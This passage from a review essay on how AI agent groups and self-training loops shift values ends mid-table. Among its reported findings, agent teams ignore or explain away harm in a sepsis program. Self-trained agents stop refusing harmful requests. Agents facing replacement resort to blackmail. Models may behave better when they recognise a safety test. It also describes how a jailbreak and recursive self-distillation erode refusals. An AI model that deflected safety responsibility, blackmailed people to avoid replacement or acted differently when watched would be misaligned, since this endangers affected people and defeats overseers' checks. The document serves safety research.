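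More discussion does not necessarily polarize a group. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated a group polarization experiment and added rules of behaviour to the agents' instructions. Some rules led to more discussion without making the groups' opinions more extreme.

Conformity seems to be a more common problem. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares human and AI groups and finds that AI agents follow their peers' answers more closely than people do. This helps the group when the majority has a better answer, but an agent that follows the majority to a worse answer even once can lose the group the best answer available.

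*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a simulated panel of five advisers. Four leaned towards a safe policy and grew impatient to "finalize" it, and the fifth eventually accepted their choice. In groups with a leader, the leader rarely moved far from their first judgment, whatever the advisers said. Both patterns look more like groupthink than polarization.

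Agents can also sound more united than they are. According to *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), their wording can become very similar even when their numerical opinions have moved only moderately.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

AI groups also lose information, but apparently in a different way from human groups. In experiments with hidden profiles, people often never mention the facts that only they know. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents state almost all of their facts at the beginning and then drop them.

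Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 break 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and mark as critical those that could change how a reader judged the issue. Each agent started with some of the facts and a "yes" or "no" position. After three rounds of discussion, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement, depending on the model, the material and who could read whose messages.

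Much of this loss came from the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts when they discussed news stories, but only 19% when they went through three rounds without reading each other's messages. The facts they kept also tended to be more general. For example, a group discussing a basic income might remember that a trial went well but forget that it lasted only a year.

The facts missing from the final statements often seem to matter. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining anywhere in the group would give a misleading picture in 58% of the news stories and 65% of the moral disputes. However, any summary has to leave something out, and the missing facts may still be in earlier messages.

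Wan and colleagues also selected clear-cut disputes that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts, and found that groups got 19% of them wrong. This probably overstates the harm from discussion, because the single model might also have got some of them wrong on a second attempt.

As the facts disappeared, the agents' positions converged. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority agreed with the answer the model gives when asked directly. With only two possible answers, chance would produce agreement in roughly half of cases, so the model's leaning has a clear but moderate influence.

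Instructing agents to be stubborn kept their positions varied but did little to preserve the facts. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts in the news stories, while a group of three versions of GPT kept only 36%. Most of this advantage may come from including models that lose fewer facts, and little from the mixture itself. When every agent could read every other, groups consisting only of GPT-4.1, Gemini or Qwen kept 32%, 65% and 72% respectively, and their average of 56% is close to the mixed group's 60%.

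The format of a discussion also affects how much information a group keeps and how much its members have in common. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, had groups of five agents discuss 40 short news items in five formats. When the agents repeatedly pooled their contributions, they came to share more claims and views, but the group covered fewer distinct claims. When they passed ideas from one agent to the next, the group kept a wider range of information, but its members had less of it in common. Designers may therefore have to give up some agreement to keep more of what the agents know.

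### Conventions that form within the group

The clearest experiment on new norms uses a game with arbitrary choices. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) created groups of 24 agents and repeatedly paired two of them at random. Each picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. An agent could see only its own last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

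All the groups settled on a single letter, and those using three of the four models did so within about fifteen rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The convention arose from agents trying to match each agent they met, without anyone asking the groups to agree.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when the agents' first choices, made with no history, showed no significant preference. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, and they traced how it arose by limiting the choice to two letters.

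Suppose an agent choosing between the letters M and Q has failed to match its partner twice, once when it picked M and its partner picked Q, and once the other way round. After one such history, agents picked M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, they picked Q only 45% of the time, whereas agents with no preference between the letters would have picked Q 85% of the time. So the individual agents were biased, but only in how they reacted to past games, and a test of their first choice could not reveal this.

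Safety testing often examines one model at a time with no history. Such testing would miss a slight asymmetry in how a model responds to failure, which could still determine what a large group of its copies ends up doing.

A determined minority can overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. Once there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched. It took more of them to overturn a letter that groups tended to favour. In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough.

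Letters in a game, like accents, are much simpler than moral values. The experiment shows that AI groups can form norms nobody chose, but not whether good arguments would stop a bad norm from spreading the same way.

### Moral judgment in groups of copies

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing value drift. The researchers gave six models standard moral dilemmas and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to harm one person to benefit others. A model either answered alone or discussed the dilemma with one or two copies of itself for up to six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgment.

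In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, all six models found the harm more acceptable after discussion. The odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. GPT-4.1's ratings changed significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person to save several.

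Groups of people shift in the same direction as groups of AI models. Recent research attributes the human shift to people paying more attention to consequences, but Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation for the shift in the models. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents became more willing to break a moral rule when breaking it did the most good. Groups of Llama 3.3 agents also became more favourable to some actions with the worst overall outcomes, which is hard to call utilitarian.

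Six models from several developers made this shift, and it concerns a question on which many people have firm values. The cause may be repeated reconsideration rather than interaction with other agents. The groups had several rounds to reconsider, while the models that worked alone gave one judgment. A single model that reconsidered its own answer six times might shift just as far.

It is also unclear whether the shift was drift or learning. The copies may have thought of good arguments for sacrificing one person, or they may have become more permissive only because each reply built on the last. A useful test would be to show a fresh copy the arguments from a discussion, without the ratings or the back-and-forth. If the fresh copy did not change its mind, it is very unlikely that the arguments persuaded the group.

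### Moltbook

Most of these experiments lasted no more than twenty rounds. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, provided a much larger test outside the laboratory. It resembles Reddit, but only AI agents can post, comment and vote. People take part by running an agent.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity by 27,269 AI agents. Within days, agents were writing about government, trade and religion. The best-known example is Crustafarianism, a religion with five tenets and a lobster god. It treats consciousness as a kind of moulting. The agents appeared to have invented shared beliefs in less than a week.

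But the shared fictions were a small part of Moltbook. The Crustafarian forum had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one in 900 posts on the site. Agents also rarely had back-and-forth conversations. About 89% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only 4% of pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that agents on Moltbook were influencing each other and found almost none. The average content of the site's posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained very different from one another, and the agents did not move towards the average over time. After an agent commented on a post, its own writing did not become more similar to that post. Agents also did not write more of the kind of content that had earned them votes. When Li and colleagues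 asked on the site which members were influential, the agents did not reach a consensus.

By contrast, *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that agents shifted towards the kinds of post that attract votes and away from the roles their owners gave them. Li and colleagues' results on votes are fairly convincing, because they compared the agents' behaviour with what would happen if the votes were shuffled at random. But their method measures how similar two texts are overall, so it could miss an agent that changes its opinion while still writing about the same subject.

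Moltbook also gets substantial outside input. Posting peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people prompt many of the agents. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination among about 14% of the agents, often consistent with one owner running several accounts. The largest such operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

The stability of Moltbook's agents is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent that keeps returning to its owner's instructions has a reason to stay the same that an isolated group would lack. Moltbook's agents can also ignore each other, while in most laboratory studies every agent has to read the others' messages and respond. This may be the main reason that agents converge in the laboratory but not on Moltbook.

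### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A group can also act against its members' values even when those values haven't changed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same Claude model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

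The program could not meet both the safety goal and the savings goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of those 28, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445. The task therefore tested whether the agents would put safety or savings first.

Teams had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for a part of the program. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But greater ability did not always make teams less safe. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models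 had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Each agent worked on its own part, and none was responsible for making sure the whole program was safe.

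On average, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. The difference was only 4 points among runs that matched on whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This fits the explanation well, although the runs with testing may also have differed in other ways. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

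Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's code helped little, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models with the sepsis task but did not help reliably elsewhere. Telling each programming agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program was also unreliable, perhaps because each of the eight agents could still leave the work to the others.

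Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, worked much better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. Teams with a lead did more testing and fixing. The specification seems to have made each programmer more cautious, but it did not lead to more testing.

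The assigned safety lead did very well, even though experiments with people suggest that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for a sincere dissenter. One likely reason is that the lead could fix the problem without persuading anybody, while a devil's advocate can only argue. The role also matched the model's usual behavior, since a single copy tended to protect patients when it had the whole job.

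Combining a lead with a document nearly restored single-agent behaviour for most models in both programming tasks. It was also the most effective remedy when teams of Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and treated a single agent's choices as the standard. The remedies can therefore bring a team back to what one copy of the model would do, but they cannot correct a leaning that every copy shares.

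## AI models trained on their own outputs and judgements

Because self-training changes a model's weights, a shift in values in one round becomes the starting point for the next. Most self-training repeats the same steps:

1. **Generate.** The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. **Judge.** A person, a program, another model or the model itself compares the answers.
3. **Keep.** The training program keeps the answers the judge prefers and discards the rest.
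4. **Train.** It adjusts the weights to make answers like those more likely.
5. **Repeat.** The changed model writes the next set of answers.

Developers usually want the loop to improve a skill, such as mathematics. But if the answers the judge picks also happen to express some value, the loop will strengthen that value too.

### Loops already in use

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against a written list of principles, rewrites it and trains on the new version. An AI model also uses the principles to give feedback on answers. Training cannot change the principles, so they serve as a fixed outside reference, but a model interprets them in each case.

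Self-rewarding models have less to keep their values from drifting. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) describes them as judging their own outputs and training on the resulting preferences. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each round of training squares the odds between them, the likelier answer rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. This helps if the likelier answer is usually correct, as it may be in arithmetic, but on a question of values it only strengthens the model's existing leaning.

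In self-play, a model sets its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model invented programming puzzles and solved them, while a Python program checked the answers. The model got no reward for inventing a puzzle it always or never solved. For any other puzzle, the reward was 1 minus its success rate, so the reward for a puzzle it solved a quarter of the time was 0.75. This training used no human-written puzzles, and it raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general model and by 15.2 for one specialised in programming.

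Python provides an outside check on whether an answer is correct, but not on the model's values. A version of the system built on Llama 3.1 8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment". *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that self-play can reinforce unsafe reasoning if nothing supervises the steps between question and answer. Without such supervision, the steps only have to lead to correct answers.

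### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders want to know how much each round of selection will change a herd. They estimate it with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the average of the animals chosen as parents minus the average of the whole herd. The heritability, h², is the fraction of this difference that passes to the next generation, and R is the resulting change in the herd's average. If a herd averages 500 kg, the chosen parents average 540 kg and h² is 0.4, the next generation should average 516 kg.

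In self-training, a model's candidate answers take the place of the herd and the answers the judge keeps take the place of the parents. S is then the covariance term in Price's equation, which earlier measured how a community changes when its mildest members leave. If training moves the model all the way to the average of the kept answers, h² is 1 and the whole difference carries over. A simple estimate of the difference is

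shift per round = spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores on the value in question. Agreement is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the judge's preferences and those scores.

Suppose the value is a taste for risk, measured as the share of answers that choose a gamble over a safe payment. It starts at 0.40, with a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5. Selection shifts it by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the new value is 0.55. With an agreement of −0.5, it would fall to 0.25. With an agreement of zero, it would change only by chance, as in random drift.

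The formula leaves out how strict the judge is. This omission works if the judge keeps two answers out of six, because if the scores follow a bell curve, the best two average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to 1. Keeping only the best answer would shift the value by about a third more.

### Following a value through the loop

In July 2026 a researcher tested this rule on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first trained a value into each model. Some versions preferred risky gambles, and others described themselves as writing insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six candidate answers per prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred. The model then trained on those two, and the researcher measured the value again using separate prompts. The experiment varied the judge and the sources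 of the candidates and alternatives.

The models mostly moved towards the answers the judge had kept. Over 340 rounds, predicting that the next value would equal the average of the kept answers gave a mean error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.128, so using the kept answers was only modestly better for predicting one round ahead.

The product of spread and agreement explained 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the average candidate. The arithmetic of selection makes a close match likely when all three quantities come from the same round, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

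In a harder test, the rule forecast a whole run using only measurements from the first round. Its mean error for the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error rose slightly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the movement came in the first few rounds, and then the values levelled off.

A loss of variety would help to explain why they levelled off. If every answer either takes the gamble or refuses it, and a share x of them take it, the spread cannot exceed √(x(1 − x)). This limit is 0.5 when x is 0.5, 0.3 when x is 0.9 and 0.1 when x is 0.99. The judge can therefore move a value less as it nears either end of the scale.

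The forecasts assume that agreement stays constant, but it can change during a run. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, some values rose and others fell. A judge's agreement depends on the answers it is given, and training keeps changing those answers, so a chance difference early on can change what the judge rewards later. This variation is strong evidence of value drift, because a different random seed is not a reason to value gambling more or less.

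The researcher also added random variation to the forecasts to account for imprecise measurement, inconsistent judging and imperfect training. The final values of the simulated runs had a standard deviation of 0.387, close to the 0.370 of the real runs. The range that should have contained 80% of the real final values contained 89%, so the forecasts slightly overstated the uncertainty.

### Changing the candidates or the judge

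Two further experiments changed the terms of the formula directly. In the first, a model's answers had become so similar that its value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the judge could shift the value again. In the second, a model's preference for risk had risen almost to the top of the scale with the original model as judge. The researcher replaced that judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answer, which made the agreement −1, and the preference for risk fell.

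Each intervention worked in a single experiment, so the evidence is thin, but the results suggest that the right remedy depends on which term is causing the problem. Adding variety helps when a good judge has too little to choose from, but it gives a bad judge more influence over the outcome.

The experiment was also limited by its small models, its loops of only a few rounds, and training that only imitated the selected answers. The score for insecure code came from three fixed questions about the model's coding habits, so it measured how the model described itself, not the code it wrote. A newly installed preference for gambling may be easier to change than a value that a developer has reinforced throughout training.

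### When the variety runs out

Researchers studied how self-training reduces variety before they studied how it affects values. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, which happens when each new model trains on the output of the one before. The rarest material disappears first, and the text can eventually become repetitive or meaningless. This can happen even if no judge prefers repetitive text. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several later studies that found similar losses.

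Training a model on its own judgements can speed up the narrowing. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) examines a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one it judged better and one it judged worse. As training goes on, the two kinds of answer become more alike, until the model can learn almost nothing from comparing them. In terms of the breeder's equation, there is almost no variation left to select from. The model may then look stable, but only because the answers it judges are so similar.

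Scores on the task being trained can hide this problem. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier research in which repeated training made a model's first attempt at a problem more likely to succeed, but also made its answers less varied and its performance on unfamiliar problems worse. In another case, models that rewarded themselves for agreeing with their own answers learned to ignore the question and give a fixed reply, which kept earning the reward because it was consistent.

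### Whether isolation must make a system less safe

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of AI agents cannot simultaneously keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start. They call this the self-evolution trilemma.

Their argument imagines an ideal system that gives every possible text exactly the probability that human standards of safety would give it. They call this ideal π* and measure a real system's safety by how close its outputs are to it. Write Θ_t for the system's weights after t rounds. The first version learned something about human values from its original training, but in isolation each later version learns only from the outputs of the one before. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

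I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about human values from the weights. By the same rule, when people play a game of passing on a whispered message, later players cannot know more about the original message than the first player told them, however long they discuss it.

The inequality shows that information about human values cannot grow, but not that it must shrink. The two sides can stay equal forever, as when people copy a text without mistakes. The amount of information also does not determine how safe a system is, because a system that always did the opposite of what people value would reveal as much about human values as one that always respected them. An isolated system could become safer by acting more consistently on the information it already has.

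To argue that safety actually declines, Wang and colleagues add assumptions about rare cases. Suppose one in 5,000 of a system's outputs shows it handling a particular emergency well, and each round of training uses 2,000 outputs. The probability that none of them involves the emergency is

(1 − 1/5,000)^2,000 ≈ 67%

Wang and colleagues assume that if neither the emergency nor anything similar appears in a round, the probability of such outputs tends to shrink by a fixed fraction, apart from a small error. Over many such rounds, the system loses the behaviour.

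But this assumption covers only the rounds in which the case is missing. If the emergency appears once among the 2,000 outputs, its share is two and a half times the usual one, and training should make it more common. When copying is unbiased, these gains balance the losses on average, as in random drift. Most systems would therefore eventually lose a rare behaviour, but in a few it would spread.

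Whether a system forgets how to handle rare cases also depends a lot on which cases it treats as similar. A system might refuse to explain how to make a rare poison because it is generally reluctant to help people hurt each other. Ordinary requests would keep that reluctance in use even if the poison never came up. If the system had instead learned a separate rule for each poison, it could forget the rules for the rare ones. A training loop could also include rare cases generated on purpose, rather than only those that happen to appear.

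This measure of safety also counts a loss of harmless variety as a decline. A system that refused every request would be far from π*, although it would be useless rather than dangerous. Wang and colleagues formally conclude only that isolated self-training typically moves a system away from the ideal once parts of the safe behaviour have become too rare to appear reliably in the training data, which is more cautious than their claim of impossibility.

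The researchers also ran an experiment with agents based on Qwen3-8B. In the first version, one agent wrote questions and another answered them, and both trained on the results for 20 rounds using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The researchers tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, using an attack designed to break through refusals. The average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The agents also became worse at choosing true answers to factual questions. In the second version, agents stored what they had learned in a memory. Their responses became harmful more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster.

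A starting score of 3.6 means the attack already worked well before any self-training. The experiment therefore shows weaker resistance to attack, which may not affect ordinary users. It is also unclear whether isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues followed the Dr. Zero framework, which gives its agents an external search engine, so the loop was not fully isolated unless they removed the search engine. They compared two self-training systems but did not include one trained for just as long on human-written questions.

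### Safety after training for other goals

Other experiments find that self-training for one skill can make a model less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* to mean self-improvement that takes an unintended and harmful direction. They tested four Absolute Zero models and a Llama model that had trained on planning tasks it generated itself, and all five became less safe. In two of the Absolute Zero models, tests every ten training steps showed a gradual decline in safety over 200 steps.

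The self-generated training data contained no openly harmful material. Extra safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An agent that learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures changed more visibly. After the training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

Judging outputs and keeping the preferred ones can cause value drift even without training. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the best way to organise an AI system for writing code. The program settled on a design that produces three drafts and has a model combine them into one answer. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining model tended to favour the more detailed draft, which could be more harmful when the request was harmful. In terms of the breeder's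 equation, selection for detail could also favour harmfulness because the two were correlated.

An agent's memory can make the change sudden. A simulated customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply by round 60.

Even a good judge may not prevent such side effects. In an evolutionary model of how developers select AI systems, Eicher (2026) found that deceptive beliefs could become permanent even when test scores correlated at 0.8 with a system's true value. Deception fell significantly only when the model combined better evaluators, changing tests and new variation.

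Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured the decline in three other small models trained with Absolute Zero and another self-training method. All three initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests, but only about 70% to 75% after 500 steps. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, and the rates then levelled off. The models improved at reasoning over the same period.

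It is still unclear how much of this comes from the closed loop. Earlier studies found that training on harmless examples written by people can also weaken refusals. A model trained only on mathematics for 500 steps might refuse less often, whoever wrote the exercises. To separate the two causes, researchers could train one copy of the model on problems it generated and another on human-written problems of similar difficulty.

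### A small push repeated many times

In self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would if it had been given some extra text, but without seeing that text. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated this many times in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, with each new version teaching the next. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models answered safely. The extra text was a harmless remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

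The models gradually stopped refusing. On a separate test of 440 unsafe questions, Qwen3 14B complied with 31% at first and 97% after training with "Excellent". Phi-4 14B went from 26% to 94%. The researchers took the later figures from the most harmful stage of training, where scores on two safety tests were highest. The models kept their ability to do mathematics and follow instructions, so ordinary tests of ability would have missed the change.

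No judge chose harmful answers in this loop. The researchers think the remark slightly changed the first few words of an answer, and each round of training strengthened the change. For example, if each round multiplied the odds of complying by 1.2, a model that complied 31% of the time at the start would comply 35% of the time after one round and about 97% after 24. This resembles the explanation of spiritual bliss in self-conversation, except that here the shift is in the model's weights.

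The content of the remark matters. Compliance fell or stayed about the same when the remark was "Do not help with my request". But in another version, a simulated user praised the model for refusing, and compliance still rose to as much as 64%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not make the models unsafe. They then searched for harmless prompts that would, and training on those raised Qwen's compliance to 83%. This is evidence that harmless-looking data can be dangerous, though a developer would be unlikely to pick such prompts by accident.

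The effect was larger in bigger models. After the same training with "Excellent", compliance rose by 64 percentage points in Qwen3 32B, the largest model tested, while the smallest model at first became less compliant. Larger models respond more to extra text, so each round may change them more. The experiment covered only two model families, and it is unknown whether the trend continues in much larger models.

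### Loops that stay stable or improve

Self-training does not always make a model less safe. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) concludes that further rounds of training mostly leave a model where the first round left it. If so, large shifts would need an additional cause, such as a biased judge or a remark that pushes the model in the same direction each time.

Liu and colleagues kept their models' refusal rates stable during self-training by penalising changes to internal features that help to produce refusals. These were less than 2% of the features they examined, but switching them off in a Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%. With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95%, and the models' reasoning improved about as much as it did without the penalty. The method also made the models somewhat too cautious, and they could refuse up to 18% of harmless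 requests. It is useful only if the original model's refusals are worth preserving.

A loop can also improve a model's conduct when the model is its own judge. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.6-27B a written description of how it should behave, adapted partly from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The model invented pairs of moral dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. For each dilemma, it wrote a marking scheme, produced 16 answers and trained on the best one that fully complied with the description.

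In simulated offices where an AI agent was about to be replaced, the original model took harmful actions, such as blackmail, 79.1% of the time. After training, this fell to 3.8%. In a different test, the model's score for harmful tool use fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and it remained just as good at harmless tasks. The training contained only single exchanges about dilemmas, so the improvement carried over to longer tasks with tools. However, models can sometimes recognise a safety test and may behave better in one than elsewhere.

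The judge's design made a large difference. When a reinforcement-learning version scored answers only against the general description, harmful tool use rose slightly, to 26.7. Using only the marking schemes reduced it to 16.1 but did little to prevent blackmail and similar actions. Combining the two worked better. A description that covered only safety prevented the most misconduct but made the model worse at harmless tasks.

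SIGMA shows that a model can use its existing abilities to follow a description of values more closely. It does not refute Wang and colleagues, because people supplied the description and the loop could not change it. The same process could make a model follow a bad description more closely, since the model judges its answers by the values it has been given. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round of self-training. In a second round, the changed model would write the dilemmas and judge the answers, so any mistake in how it had learned to interpret the description could affect both.

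## Which outside anchors keep a loop in place

SIGMA's written description of good behaviour was an outside anchor, because training could not change it. Anchors differ in where the correction comes from:

| Anchor | Source of the correction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Observations or texts that the loop did not produce | Recent human writing added to a model's training data |
| Test | The result of an action or calculation | Running a program to see whether it works |
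| Fixed reference | An earlier state that nobody updates | A frozen copy of a model, or a constitution |
| Outside judge | A person or model that the loop does not train | Researchers who choose between proposals |
| Comparison of loops | Differences between separate runs | Ten groups that deliberate without contact |

Coherence within a loop does not anchor it. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) measure how strongly each message in a conversation shapes the next, using only the messages. They note that a system can stay coherent by this measure while doing the wrong task.

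### New data

If developers train each new model only on the previous model's output, errors build up. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the earlier data, including the original, and adding each model's output to it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When new data replaced the old, the models got worse with every generation, and one tenth-generation model wrote "It was other" in the middle of a story. When the data accumulated, the models stayed as good as the first or improved slightly.

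The mathematics is simplest for linear regression, where each model fits a line to noisy points that the previous model generated. If the first model has an average squared error of E, the error after n generations is

replacing: n × E

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

With accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the model 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum of 1/n² over all generations never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is therefore about 1.63E with accumulation, compared with 100E with replacement.

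The larger amount of data does not fully explain the result. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with an ever larger set of generated stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the old data worked less well for pictures of faces, where the models preserved major differences, such as gender, but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so an anchor doesn't have to come from people as long as it comes from outside the loop.

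Keeping the old data limits the error without correcting it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a simple model that estimates the average and spread of a bell curve. If the model starts with real data and afterwards adds only its own output to that data, the expected squared error of its estimated average never exceeds twice the starting value, but it never falls to zero. If real samples keep arriving, even a small fixed share eventually removes the error. The real samples do not need to be labeled as real.

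The initial error can take a very long time to disappear. In this set-up, if a share r of every batch is real and N is the total amount of data, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N^r. With r at 50%, halving the error takes four times as much data. With r at 10%, it takes 2^10, or about 1,000 times as much. The real share can decline over time and the error will still disappear, but only if the decline is slow. If r_t is the real share of batch t and all batches are the same size, the error disappears only if the sum of r_t/t grows without limit. A share that falls like 1/ln t meets this condition, but one that falls like 1/√t does not.

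Other results are less encouraging. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), current evidence suggests that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and more human data is needed than earlier work implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, remained stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the error from cutting the generating process short can cause progressive drift by itself, even when fresh data arrives in every round.

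Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in the set-ups. Turgeman and Tirer keep every earlier sample, and their model can match the real data exactly. In the two diffusion studies, each model trains only on fresh data and the latest model's output. Real networks also make systematic errors that more data may not remove. The optimistic theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much real data a working system needs.

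Adding real data also does not make a loop's own output useful for training. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes earlier research in which models trained on accumulated real and generated data were worse than models trained on real data alone. Averages can also hide the loss of rare material, so *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of a chosen rare group will fall below a set fraction of its original level.

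*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. That is plausible for a model that keeps training on its own output, but a developer who has kept the original data can train a new one.

### Tests against the world

A test adds information that depends on the outside world. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small language models revise their own previous answers ten times, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanations and reflection. In half the sequences, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a confirmed fact.

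In sequences without a check, the amount of text that changed from one version to the next fell by 55% between the early and late rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models were mostly rewording their answers, including the mistakes. In sequences with a check, the amount of change rose by 28% after the check.

The 28% figure measures how much text was edited, not how many new ideas appeared. Any new information, even a false "fact", would probably make a model rewrite more. The experiment shows that an outside check can restart a stalled loop, but not that it leads to better answers. In *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling accepts that models can correct themselves when they have contact with the world, and notes that the study did not cover larger models. Stalling also differs from drift, since these models kept their old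 mistakes instead of making new ones.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether the outside check leads to better results. An AI agent repeatedly edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. A simulation of the visitors, which the agent could not access, determined how many signed up. The agent had six attempts per run, and an evaluator decided whether to keep each change. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

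| Evaluator | Useless or harmful changes it accepted | Improvements it accepted | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| A stronger AI model that read the files and changes | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
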